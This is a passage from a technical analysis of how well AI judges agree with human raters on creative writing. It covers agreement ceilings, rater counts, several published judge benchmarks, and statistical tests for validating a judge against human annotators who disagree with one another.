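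The kappas for naturalness and length are not directly comparable. Naturalness has four ordered levels, and its kappa treats a one-step disagreement as a ninth as serious as a three-step one, while the kappa for length treats all disagreements as equally serious. The test set also includes answers written to sound robotic, and such obvious cases make agreement easier. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the second annotation as an audit of label stability, not a full estimate of human agreement. The results are still a reason not to guess a criterion's reliability from its name, since people may recognise robotic prose at once but disagree over whether three sentences are enough.

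### The agreement ceiling

Human disagreement limits how often any judge can agree with readers, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose a criterion has two possible marks and, on each story, a share *p* of readers (more than half) choose the same one. The judge matches this majority with probability *q*. We want to know how often the judge agrees with a randomly chosen reader.

They can agree in two ways. Both may take the majority view, which happens with probability $pq$, or both may take the minority view, with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$. Adding these gives

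$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q$$

This assumes that the judge's errors don't depend on which reader we picked. The table shows the result for a contested criterion, where 70% of readers hold the majority view (roughly the split reported for everyday preferences), and for one where 95% do.

| Who is compared with a random reader | Agreement at p = 0.7 | Agreement at p = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
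| A judge that always matches the majority | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| A judge that matches it 80% of the time | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| A judge that matches it 70% of the time | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| A coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Another random reader | 0.58 | 0.905 |

The top row shows the highest agreement a judge can reach. At p = 0.7, a judge that always matches the majority agrees with only 70% of readers, 20 points more than a coin flip would. A developer who sees 62% agreement might discard the judge as barely better than guessing, although it matches the majority on four stories out of five.

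If 30% of careful readers disagree with the majority on each story, for example by hearing one voice where the rest hear two, then two readers agree 58% of the time. If the majority view is "met" for half of the stories, kappa between two readers is 0.16, and even a perfect judge, which always gives the majority view, has a kappa of only 0.40 with a single reader. The conventional thresholds are therefore very demanding for matters of taste. For two readers to reach 0.8 under the same conditions, about 95% of readers would have to share the majority view on every story. Training raters can remove carelessness and misunderstandings, but 0.8 is out of reach if careful readers still split 70 to 30.

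The table also shows why a judge's agreeing with people as often as they agree with one another proves little. At p = 0.7, a judge reaches that rate even if it gets the majority view wrong on 30% of the stories. A judge can also exceed that rate without being more perceptive than any reader, because it only has to side with the majority more often than an individual does.

In the proposal study, for example, the instructors' weighted agreement with each other was 0.76 on the 31 criteria that Zyska and colleagues gave to language models. When seven models scored all the criteria in a single prompt, five agreed with the instructors more than the instructors agreed with each other, at up to 0.80, and Llama 3.3 matched the instructors' 0.76. Yet Llama 3.3 described the research question in one draft as clearly formulated, when both instructors had complained that there wasn't one. The instructors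 had given that draft different scores, 1 and 0 points out of 2, even though they found the same fault. Zyska and colleagues warn that noisy human labels can create the illusion that a model matches human judgment.

Comparing two judges also becomes harder, because the difference in their agreement is $(2p-1)$ times the difference in their accuracy. Judges that match the majority 80% and 70% of the time differ by 9 points of agreement at p = 0.95, but by only 4 points at p = 0.7. The number of ratings needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so the contested criterion (p = 0.7) requires about five times as many. If both judges mark the same stories and err independently, about 1,850 stories with one human rating each are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, compared with about 360 at p = 0.95.

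*p* varies across real stories, which affects which errors the measure detects. On a story that splits readers 55 to 45, siding with the minority lowers a judge's agreement by 10 percentage points. On a story that splits them 95 to 5, it lowers agreement by 90. A judge that errs only on close calls will therefore score near the ceiling, which is arguably the right result.

### What more raters buy

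A common remedy is to collect several ratings of each item and treat the majority vote as the correct rating, or gold label. Suppose three readers each hold the true majority view with probability p = 0.7. The vote matches that view if at least two of them hold it, which happens with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$. The gold label therefore still differs from the majority view for more than one story in five.

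Researchers who use average scores instead of votes can turn to the Spearman–Brown formula from the previous section. We can rearrange it to give the number of raters *k* needed for a reliability of *R* when two raters' scores correlate at *r*:

$$k = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

In the 70:30 example, if "met" and "not met" are equally common, the correlation between two readers is 0.16, the same as their kappa. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would then require averaging 21 readers per story, from 0.8 × 0.84 / (0.16 × 0.2).

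| Readers per story | Vote matches the true majority | Reliability of the average | Perfect judge's agreement with one reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 90.1% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 21 | 97.4% | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The last column stays the same because adding raters makes the majority view easier to identify but doesn't change how many people disagree with it. With 21 readers, a developer can be fairly sure what most people think of the brothers' voices, but 30% of the audience will still disagree.

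Adding raters per story is also not always the best use of a budget. If a developer only wants to know which of two judges follows the majority more often, and new stories cost nothing, collecting one rating on each of many stories is better. At p = 0.7, using three votes per story takes roughly one and a half times as many ratings for the same precision. But finding out which stories are contested requires several ratings per story.

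As with the creativity panels, a high published reliability may describe the raters' average score rather than any one rater's scores. For the coherence of answers in one of their economics tasks, Baumartz and colleagues report an alpha of 0.30 but a reliability of 0.85 for the averaged scores. The raters were unanimous on only 16.5% of the answers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging over three raters would raise 0.30 to only about 0.56. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the 0.85 figure excludes consistent differences in strictness between raters, which alpha counts as disagreement.

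### How physicians compare

Medicine is a useful comparison because its questions usually have more definite answers than questions of taste, and its raters are experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that the original HealthBench paper found 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, and the same range between the judge model and physicians. By the arithmetic above, we would expect this match if the judge is about as likely as a single physician to side with the majority, but it does not show that the judge has reached the ceiling.

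*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* also analyses 60,896 yes-or-no ratings by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, so their agreement looks slightly higher here than in the original range, presumably because the two figures count different things. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, which alone would produce a good deal of agreement by chance. Correcting for this gives an agreement of a little under 0.4. For comparison, alpha for the coherence of the German students' answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.64.

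Very little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. A few bad criteria don't explain the disagreement either. Differences between criteria explain 15.8% of the variation in whether an answer passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most of the variation is specific to the particular case, and it includes both real differences of opinion and momentary carelessness.

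We can estimate the ceiling from these figures. If two random physicians agree with probability *a*, and every case is equally contested, the earlier formula gives

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

About 78% of physician pairs agreed. If physicians split in the same proportion on every case, a perfect judge would agree with a single physician 87% of the time. If they were instead unanimous on some cases and evenly divided on the rest, the ceiling would be 78%, the same as the agreement between two physicians. The actual ceiling is probably somewhere in between, since physicians tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and to split on borderline ones. Most cases had only two ratings, so when those differ, we can't tell whether the profession is evenly divided or one physician in ten dissents.

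## How well do AI judges match people on creative writing?

Published estimates of how often AI judges agree with people about creative writing range from barely above chance to about 90%. The studies used different texts, gave the judges different amounts of help, and defined agreement differently. Those choices determine which estimate, if any, applies to a judge that scores stories during training.

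### Pairs without obvious mistakes

The lowest estimates come from WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark introduced in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026). It has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, and the judge must pick the text in each pair that people rated higher. Ying and colleagues tried to remove clues, such as frequent grammatical errors, that would let a judge pick correctly without assessing style.

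Two creative-writing instructors planned tasks in 51 categories, which include fiction, poetry and scripts, but also functional documents such as CVs and meeting minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the plans into full prompts, such as one for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator that is now used as a cupboard. Twenty models each wrote five answers to every prompt, and an automatic filter discarded about 15% of the answers because they had serious errors or ignored the prompt.

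Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored the answers from 0 (off-topic or fundamentally flawed) to 3 (original and good enough to publish). A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and no other difference, such as a large gap in length, set the texts apart.

The requirement that two of three annotators agree is less strict than it sounds. There are only two texts to choose from, so if all three annotators have a preference, at least two must share it. The rule only removes pairs where tied scores left no two annotators on the same side, so the score gap requirement probably accounts for most of the excluded pairs. Ying and colleagues also don't report how often a fourth trained annotator would pick the same text, so there is no way to tell how close the judges came to the agreement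 ceiling.

The benchmark tested both general-purpose language models acting as judges and reward models, which are trained to rate answers. A scalar reward model returns only a number, while a generative one writes out its reasoning first. Each model has one result per language.

| Type of model | Models | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
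| General-purpose judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% to 68.7% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3% to 81.8% |

The general-purpose judges had to choose by creativity, style and emotional resonance. The annotators had far more detailed guidance, including questions for each genre, such as whether a story shows events through action and dialogue or just tells the reader about them. The judges might have done better with a detailed rubric, so the results are only indirect evidence about rubrics.

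### What the averages hide

The judges averaged 53.9%, but some scored outside the range that guessing would usually produce. A judge guessing on the 1,200 English pairs would usually score between 47% and 53%, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model, scored 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7%. At the low end, OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the 600 Chinese pairs, where guessing would usually give between 46% and 54%.

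A score that far below 50% suggests that o3 tended to prefer the texts that people rejected. The score could also result from o3 favoring whichever text appeared first, if the rejected text appeared first more often. Showing each pair in both orders would rule this out, but Ying and colleagues don't mention doing so.

The choice of judge matters even more for fiction, the genre closest to the boat story. On Chinese fiction, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators 80.2% of the time and o3 50.6%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 172 pairs, and with that many pairs a 30-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On English fiction, Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 71.0% and DeepSeek-R1 only 40.8%. A developer who picked a judge by its general reputation could easily end up with one that disagrees with the annotators more often than it agrees.

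The swings between genres are less convincing. Ying and colleagues take them as a sign that the models rely on superficial features of each genre. One of their examples is AceMath-7B, a scalar reward model that scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But almost every result for Chinese poetry is a multiple of one eleventh, which implies only about 11 pairs. The 18.2% is then 2 correct choices out of 11, and the model's true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 5% to 48%. By the same reasoning, there are about 13 pairs for Chinese role-playing, 23 for English scripts and 25 for English poetry. (The stated minimum was 20 pairs per category in each language.)

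Results from such small sets can be misleading. Thirteen of the 14 general-purpose judges scored below 50% on English scripts, but 13 of the 14 scored above 50% on Chinese scripts. Every judge saw the same few pairs, so a handful of unusual scripts could produce either pattern, and the low English scores may not reflect a serious weakness in the judges.

The results for reward models also seem to contain a copying error. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same English average and identical English results, to one decimal place, in seven of the eight genres, although they differ by a point on functional documents. This hardly affects the average of 52.7%, which would rise to only about 54% if one of the two had really scored 60%. But it weakens the claim that the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model was no better than much smaller ones, because its English results may belong to AceMath.

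The pairs are also less well matched for length than Ying and colleagues suggest. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790, so much of the difference in averages comes from a minority of very long preferred texts. Some models could have gained accuracy simply by favouring longer texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and again describes them as matched for length.

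### Reasoning or the right training data?

Ying and colleagues report in their summary that generative reward models scored 81.8%, and they suggest that judging taste may require reasoning before the verdict. That score is the best of six results and comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on English. The same model scored 73.3% on Chinese, and the other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. One scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, matched the top of that range on English. Among the general-purpose judges, models built to reason at length, such as o3, had no consistent advantage.

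They also report that a larger generative model was steadier across genres, but they compare the smaller model's results in Chinese (a standard deviation of 9.8 points) with the larger model's in English (5.5 points). In Chinese, the larger model's results varied more than the smaller model's, with a standard deviation of 13.2 points.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a different benchmark, gives a reason to doubt that scalar models are the problem. It uses human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer prompts with stories and vote for the ones they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, and the story with more votes counts as the better one. Every story had at least 10 votes, and the two totals in a pair differed by at least 25%.

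Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used a pair only if the story with more votes was also the newer one. Winners were longer than losers in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until winners were shorter as often as they were longer, and by similar amounts.

The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the pairs. Other leading models scored in the low 70s, and small open models scored between 56% and 60%. Fein and colleagues also trained their own reward models on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum. A scalar model and a generative model that gave only its verdict both reached about 78%. Training a generative model to write out its reasoning before its verdict lowered accuracy to 72%, the opposite of what *Beyond Correctness* would lead us to expect.

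A scalar model trained on story preferences can predict story preferences fairly well, at least for the readers whose preferences it was trained on. The scalar models in WritingPreferenceBench may therefore have failed because of their training rather than their numerical output. One of them, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics.

Those readers have particular tastes. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. A judge trained on this forum might give little credit to a boat story whose best feature is what the brothers leave unsaid. Votes are also a noisy measure. A winner needed only 14 votes, and many losers had close to 10, so a few more readers could have reversed the result for some pairs.

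### Where agreement reaches 90%

The highest estimates come from two studies of writing by language models. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested judges for use in training a writing model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the rubrics, some for each prompt and some for general quality. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 then used them to score an answer to each of 50 creative-writing prompts and 50 report prompts. Three human experts reviewed the scores and the reasons given for them, and marked an evaluation as "aligned" if they agreed with both. On average, they marked 89.3% of the creative-writing evaluations as aligned.

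However, approving a verdict is much easier than reaching it independently. Suppose a judge gives the boat story 7 out of 10 because the voices are distinct but the ending is predictable. A reader who would have given it 5 might still approve that score as reasonable. The experts seem to have tolerated some difference. On the prompt-specific rubrics, Gemini's scores averaged 0.89 and DeepSeek's 0.81 for the same 100 answers, yet the experts approved 89% of Gemini's evaluations and 92% of DeepSeek's. The study shows that experts seldom object to the judges' scores, but not that a judge can tell which of two good stories an expert would prefer.

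Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *RAVEL*, because their annotators rated the texts themselves. They took 200 instructions, 50 for each of four tasks, and collected nine answers to each from different models. Thirty-six annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5, two to an answer. Their kappa was 0.71, well above most of the human agreement figures in the previous section. GPT-5.2 then scored pairs of these answers, and Feng and colleagues checked whether it gave the higher score to the answer people had scored higher.

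Feng and colleagues gave the judge a scoring rubric, a list of relevant qualities (which they call traits), and a reference text, usually by a professional writer. They removed each of these in turn.

| What the judge had | Filling a gap in a text | Expanding an outline | Editing a draft | Writing from an instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| No scoring rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
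| No list of qualities | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| No reference text | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the rubric lowered agreement by 10 to 20 percentage points. The drop was largest when the model wrote a whole text from an instruction, the task most like a story prompt. This is the most direct evidence here that a rubric helps a judge assess writing.

The reference text mattered even more. When the judge had the rubric but no reference text, it agreed with people on 56% of the pairs for that task, close to the average in WritingPreferenceBench. All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests 50 pairs per task. If so, the judge agreed with people on 28 of 50 pairs, which it could have done by guessing.

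The drop may exaggerate how badly a judge would do with a rubric designed to work without a reference. Some of the rubrics define a score of 6 as matching the reference, so they make less sense when it is removed. Still, the boat-story prompt has no professional version to use as a reference, and a developer who supplied one would risk rewarding imitation.

### Why one judge can score both 57% and 98%

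Feng and colleagues' answers came from models of very different strength. In the main results of their benchmark, the models' average scores for writing from an instruction ranged from 3.5 to 7.7 out of 10. A judge comparing a story by a weak model with one by a strong model can be right most of the time even if it is quite inaccurate about individual stories.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *d* be the difference between two stories in the score that people would give them. Suppose the judge's score for each story differs from the human score by a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, the judge prefers the same story as people with probability

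$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table uses an error of one point (σ = 1).

| Gap between the two stories | Judge agrees with people |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 points | 57% |
| 0.5 points | 64% |
| 1 point | 76% |
| 2 points | 92% |
| 3 points | 98% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, and only the pairs change. An agreement rate therefore means little unless we also know how much the stories in each pair differ in quality. GRPO compares answers from one policy to one prompt, so they will often be similar in quality. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time on stories by nine different models may do much worse on eight stories by one of them.

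*LitBench* also tested one of its trained reward models on machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. Crowdworkers then compared the top-ranked story for each prompt with the bottom-ranked one. Fein and colleagues report that people's preferences agreed with the model's ranking. This is useful evidence that a judge trained on human stories can work on machine-written ones, but the test has the same problem, because the best and worst of 64 stories are the easiest to tell apart.

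The gaps between texts in WritingPreferenceBench also look large, so gap size can't fully explain the low scores on it. The preferred English texts averaged 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the rejected ones averaged 1.6. Some of that gap is probably luck. Choosing pairs with far-apart scores also favors texts whose annotators happened to be unusually generous or harsh, and new annotators would score those texts closer together.

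How well judges match people also depends on how the answers differ. Feng and colleagues' guidelines for filling a gap in a text required a score below 3 out of 5 for any answer with a factual error, pointless repetition or a mixture of languages. A judge can spot these faults without sharing anyone's taste. Ying and colleagues tried to filter out such faults so that the remaining differences were mostly between competent and original writing. Removing the easy cases makes a benchmark harder, but also more like the later stages of training, when the policy no longer makes obvious mistakes and the reward depends increasingly on taste.

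### Ranking models instead of texts

Developers often want to know which of several models writes best, and they can check a judge by comparing its ranking of the models with people's. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), who work for the company Springboards.ai, did this for marketing in *Creativity Benchmark*. They recruited 678 people from advertising, marketing and strategy through industry organisations. Sixteen models wrote short insights and campaign ideas for 100 brands, and the practitioners made 11,012 pairwise comparisons. They had no rubric and chose the response they preferred, called the two too similar, or said they weren't sure.

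Three judges (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) compared the same pairs under three sets of instructions: one favouring clear strategic thinking, one favouring surprise, and one balancing originality with craft. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, the result counted as a tie.

The rank correlations with the practitioners ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. With 16 models, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily arise by chance, and only 5 of the 27 were above that.

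No set of instructions was best for every task. When the instructions balanced originality with craft instead of stressing strategy, GPT-4o's correlation for insights rose from 0.17 to 0.52, but Claude's correlation for ordinary campaign ideas fell from 0.48 to 0.24. A rubric that improves one judge on one task therefore may not help with a different judge or task.

The correlations are low partly because people barely distinguished between the models. Practitioners would be expected to prefer the top-ranked model to the bottom-ranked one in only about 61% of comparisons. Each model appeared in about 460 comparisons for each type of task, so its win rate on each type is uncertain by nearly 5 percentage points in either direction. Most win rates were between 45% and 55%, so another group of practitioners might well have ranked the models differently. Comparing the rankings from two random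 halves of the practitioners would show how well even a perfect judge could do.

Practitioners in Australia and Britain tended to favour DeepSeek Chat, while those in the United States favoured o3. The AI judges also often put o3 near the top, although it was only in the middle of the overall human ranking. They might have agreed more with an entirely American panel.

Comparing a judge's ranking of models with people's ranking can make the judge look too good when the models differ widely. A judge that picks the better text 55% of the time can still rank the models correctly after enough comparisons, because its random errors cancel out. In training, the policy receives a reward for each story, so a good ranking of models is weak evidence that the rewards will be accurate.

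### Newer evidence

All the agreement rates above come from judges released in 2025 or earlier. The newest is GPT-5.2, which Feng and colleagues used. The rates may therefore understate how well judges released in 2026 match people on creative writing.

Papers from 2026 add evidence about the kinds of mistakes judges make, though some of them also test older models. *HoWToBench* (2026) compares five judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with human experts. The judges' scores correlated with one another at more than 0.5, but GPT-4o and GLM-4 correlated very poorly with the experts. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.67. Several judges that agree about a story may share a bias, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

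AI judges may share a preference for machine-written prose. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rated stories by humans and by AI on 11 dimensions of creativity. The model's scores differed significantly from the human scores on all 11, and it systematically favoured the AI stories. Neither the people nor the model was told who had written each story, so the preference must have come from the text itself. In training, a judge with this bias could reward a policy for sounding more like a language model.

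The cause might be the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. This training tends to make a model's writing more predictable, and it might also teach the model to prefer predictable writing when it judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tests this by following models through successive stages of training. The models' writing became more predictable, but their preferences as judges barely shifted toward predictable writing.

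The study found a more basic problem when judges had to choose the "more creative" of two stories. Every trained judge failed a simple competence check that both untrained base models passed. Given scrambled text, some trained judges stopped telling the texts apart and defaulted to one of the two answer positions. A criterion such as "the story is creative" could therefore produce confident marks that have little to do with the story. Before using such a criterion, a developer should at least check that the judge prefers an intact story to a scrambled copy.

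## How can a judge be checked against people who disagree with one another?

Developers usually check a judge by counting how often it matches the gold label, which is set by majority vote. This works when nearly everyone agrees, but otherwise the label hides how much people disagree. Suppose 51 of 100 readers say the brothers in one boat story have distinct voices, and 99 of 100 say so about another. Both stories get the label "met". A judge loses one point for marking either story "not met", even though 49 readers agree with that mark on the first story and only one does on the second.

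A match rate also has no built-in passing score. The agreement ceiling sets an upper limit on the rate, but not the minimum a judge must reach.

### Comparing the judge with each reader in turn

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose comparing the judge with individual raters instead of with their combined vote. At least three people must rate the same set of items, usually 50 to 100. The judge passes if it represents the group about as well as the group's own members do.

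Suppose three readers mark 100 versions of the boat story on whether the voices are distinct. All three agree on 52 stories. Reader A is the odd one out on 20, reader B on 16 and reader C on 12. The judge matches the majority vote on 72 stories. The readers match it on 80, 84 and 88, but that comparison favours them, because each reader's own mark is one of the three votes. The test removes this advantage by leaving out one reader at a time:

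1. Leave out reader A. On each story, compare the judge's mark and A's mark with the marks of B and C. Whichever matches more of them wins the story, and otherwise the two tie. (On a numerical scale, the score closer to the remaining readers' scores wins.)
2. Work out the share of stories on which the judge wins or ties, *J*, and the share on which A wins or ties, *H*.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from A's share, because the judge is cheaper than a person.
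4. Test whether *J* is larger than *H* − ε by more than chance would explain.
5. Repeat for B and C, correct for having run several tests, and accept the judge if it beats at least half of the readers.

The fourth step is a one-sided t-test. With *n* stories, and *s* for the standard deviation of the story-by-story differences, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{(H - J) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

A strongly negative value counts in the judge's favour. With three readers and a yes-or-no mark, the comparison between the judge and A depends only on the stories where they differ and the other two readers agree. Suppose the judge contradicts all three readers on 8 of the unanimous stories, and sides with the majority on 14 of the 20 stories where A is the lone dissenter, 10 of the 16 where B is, and 4 of the 12 where C is. With an allowance of 0.1, the results are as follows.

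| Reader left out | Judge wins | Reader wins | Ties | p-value | Does the judge beat this reader? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 14 | 8 | 78 | 0.0005 | yes |
| B | 10 | 8 | 82 | 0.003 | yes |
| C | 4 | 8 | 88 | 0.043 | no |

The last column corrects for running three tests, which give the judge three chances of a lucky result. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which sorts the p-values and compares them with stricter limits, here about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The judge's result against C would have met the usual limit of 0.05 but misses the corrected one. The judge still beats two of the three readers, so it passes.

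To rank several judges, Calderon and colleagues average *J* over the readers and interpret the result as the probability that the judge is as good as or better than a randomly chosen rater. The average is 0.92 in the example, which is less impressive than it sounds because every tie counts in the judge's favor. A judge that tossed a coin would contradict the readers on about half of the 52 unanimous stories and still score about 0.74.

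### How much the allowance matters

The judge in the example wins fewer stories than C does and leads B by only two. It passes largely because of the allowance. It would beat none of the readers with ε at 0.05 and all three with ε at 0.2.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 when the human raters are crowdworkers, 0.15 when they are trained, and 0.2 when they are experts, whose time costs more. They tested six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. Almost every model passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05. They say any value can be valid if the researcher justifies it.

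That may be reasonable for someone deciding whether to pay for more labels. It is harder to justify for a training reward, because saving money on human raters doesn't make the judge's marks more accurate.

At the suggested allowances, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets, given the right prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts choose between two chatbot conversations. Two of the results show how far this test departs from a match with the majority vote:

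| Task | How often two people agreed | GPT-4o's match with the vote | Raters GPT-4o beat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the relationship between two words (16 options) | 33% | 38% | half |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot conversations (3 options) | 66% | 68% | none |

GPT-4o passed the test on the first task even though it disagreed with most of the gold labels, but failed on the second after matching two thirds of them. The test compares the judge with the available human raters, who found the first task very hard. The second dataset was also smaller, with about 80 conversations per rater against about 170 items for the word task, which made a modest advantage harder to establish.

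Results can differ between criteria within one task. When experts rated replies to questions from queer teenagers, all the models passed when judging whether a reply was sensitive, but none passed on four of the other nine criteria. Calderon and colleagues observe that the models often did poorly on criteria that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context, and recommend testing each criterion separately.

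This advice is hard to follow when every prompt has its own rubric, as in much of the training work described earlier. A developer with 5,000 prompts and ten criteria for each would have 50,000 criteria to test, each requiring three readers and at least 50 answers. Calderon and colleagues call a similar problem, validating a judge across hundreds of domains, an open challenge, and suggest sampling representative domains. A developer could also sample criteria, or pool them into types such as "voice" and "ending", but a judge could pass on the pool and still fail on individual criteria.

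Criteria that nearly every answer meets are a problem for this test, as they are for raw agreement. In one set of news summaries, experts gave 89% the top score for factual consistency. A judge that gave every summary the top score would pass, because it would tie almost every time. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

### Testing without a fixed panel

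The Alternative Annotator Test needs the same few people to rate many of the same items. Large preference datasets seldom meet this requirement, since thousands of people may each rate a handful of answers, and the published data may not identify the raters. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative that does not use information about who gave which rating. Of the paper's 20 datasets, 11 did not meet the requirements of earlier tests.

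AltRA-Test builds pairs of panels. It draws items at random from the dataset, with repeats, until it has as many as the dataset contains. For each item it draws three human ratings, then makes a copy of this panel in which the judge's rating replaces one of the three. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for all the human panels together, $R_h$, and for all the mixed panels, $R_m$. It then repeats the whole draw several hundred times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions,

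$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

The last term, the allowance, lets the judge increase the panel's disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, by up to a tenth. If three readers have an alpha of 0.40, the mixed panel's alpha may drop to about 0.34. If they have an alpha of 0.80, it may drop only to about 0.78. The allowance therefore grows as people disagree more, whereas in the earlier test the developer chooses it.

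Omar and colleagues first tried the method on simulated ratings, where they knew the right answers and could make the judge more or less accurate than the people. With four possible labels, a judge more accurate than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. A less accurate judge passed less than 5% of the time. In the same simulations, AltRA-Test accepted more good judges than the earlier test at any given rate of accepting bad ones.

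They then tested 18 models on the 20 real datasets, which cover text, images, audio and video. In the default setting, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. When each judge used its best prompt, the figure rose to 95. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because trying several prompts and keeping the best gives a judge extra chances to pass by luck.

Their finding that about 100 items often suffice comes only from judges that passed with 300. For each of these judges, they looked for the smallest number of items with which it would also have passed. The median was 111, so more than half of these judges needed over 100 items on average. Yes-or-no ratings, the usual format for rubric criteria, need more items. In simulations with only two labels, better-than-human judges passed 82% of the time with 200 items and less often with 100. For a rubric, 200 or 300 answers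 per criterion seems safer.

The task mattered more than the choice of judge. Every judge passed at inferring a restaurant's star rating from a written review, but none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was, perhaps the text task in the collection closest to a matter of taste. On persuasiveness, the human panels had an alpha of 0.31, and replacing one person with a judge in the default setting lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed on more datasets than any other judge, lowered it to 0.06. Neither team tested a dataset devoted to creative writing.

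One of the datasets allowed an independent check because it contains photographs whose subjects are known. Omar and colleagues compared the test's verdict with the judge's real accuracy for 45 combinations of model and prompt, and the two agreed in 44. This is good evidence that the test works for recognising objects, but nobody can run the same check on stories.

### What does passing prove?

A judge only has to be roughly as good as another person from the same group to pass either test. That standard is low if the people barely agree with one another, and a developer who wants a reward signal needs to know how low it is.

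The model from the section on agreement can answer this. As before, a share *p* of readers hold the majority view of each story, and the judge matches that view with probability *q*. Take three readers and leave one out. The other two both hold the majority view with probability $p^2$ and both hold the minority view with probability $(1-p)^2$. On all other stories they split, and the judge and the left-out reader tie. The left-out reader's average lead over the judge is therefore

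$$H - J = (p - q)\left(p^2 - (1-p)^2\right) = (p-q)(2p-1)$$

With enough stories, the judge passes the Alternative Annotator Test whenever this lead is smaller than the allowance, that is, whenever

$$q > p - \frac{\varepsilon}{2p-1}$$

The same reasoning works for AltRA-Test, if "met" and "not met" are equally common and the panel has three members. The judge then passes, given enough stories, when

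$$q > p - \frac{0.3\,p(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

The table shows how often a judge must match the majority view to pass each test.

| Readers who hold the majority view | Alpha between readers | Alternative Annotator Test, ε = 0.1 | Alternative Annotator Test, ε = 0.2 | AltRA-Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.81 | 84% | 73% | 93% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 63% | 47% | 72% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 45% | 20% | 54% |

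When 95% of readers share a view, passing either test is informative. When only 70% do, a judge that tosses a coin would eventually pass the Alternative Annotator Test with an allowance of 0.1, because 50% is above the required 45%, though it would need thousands of stories. With an allowance of 0.2, it would usually pass with 200 stories.

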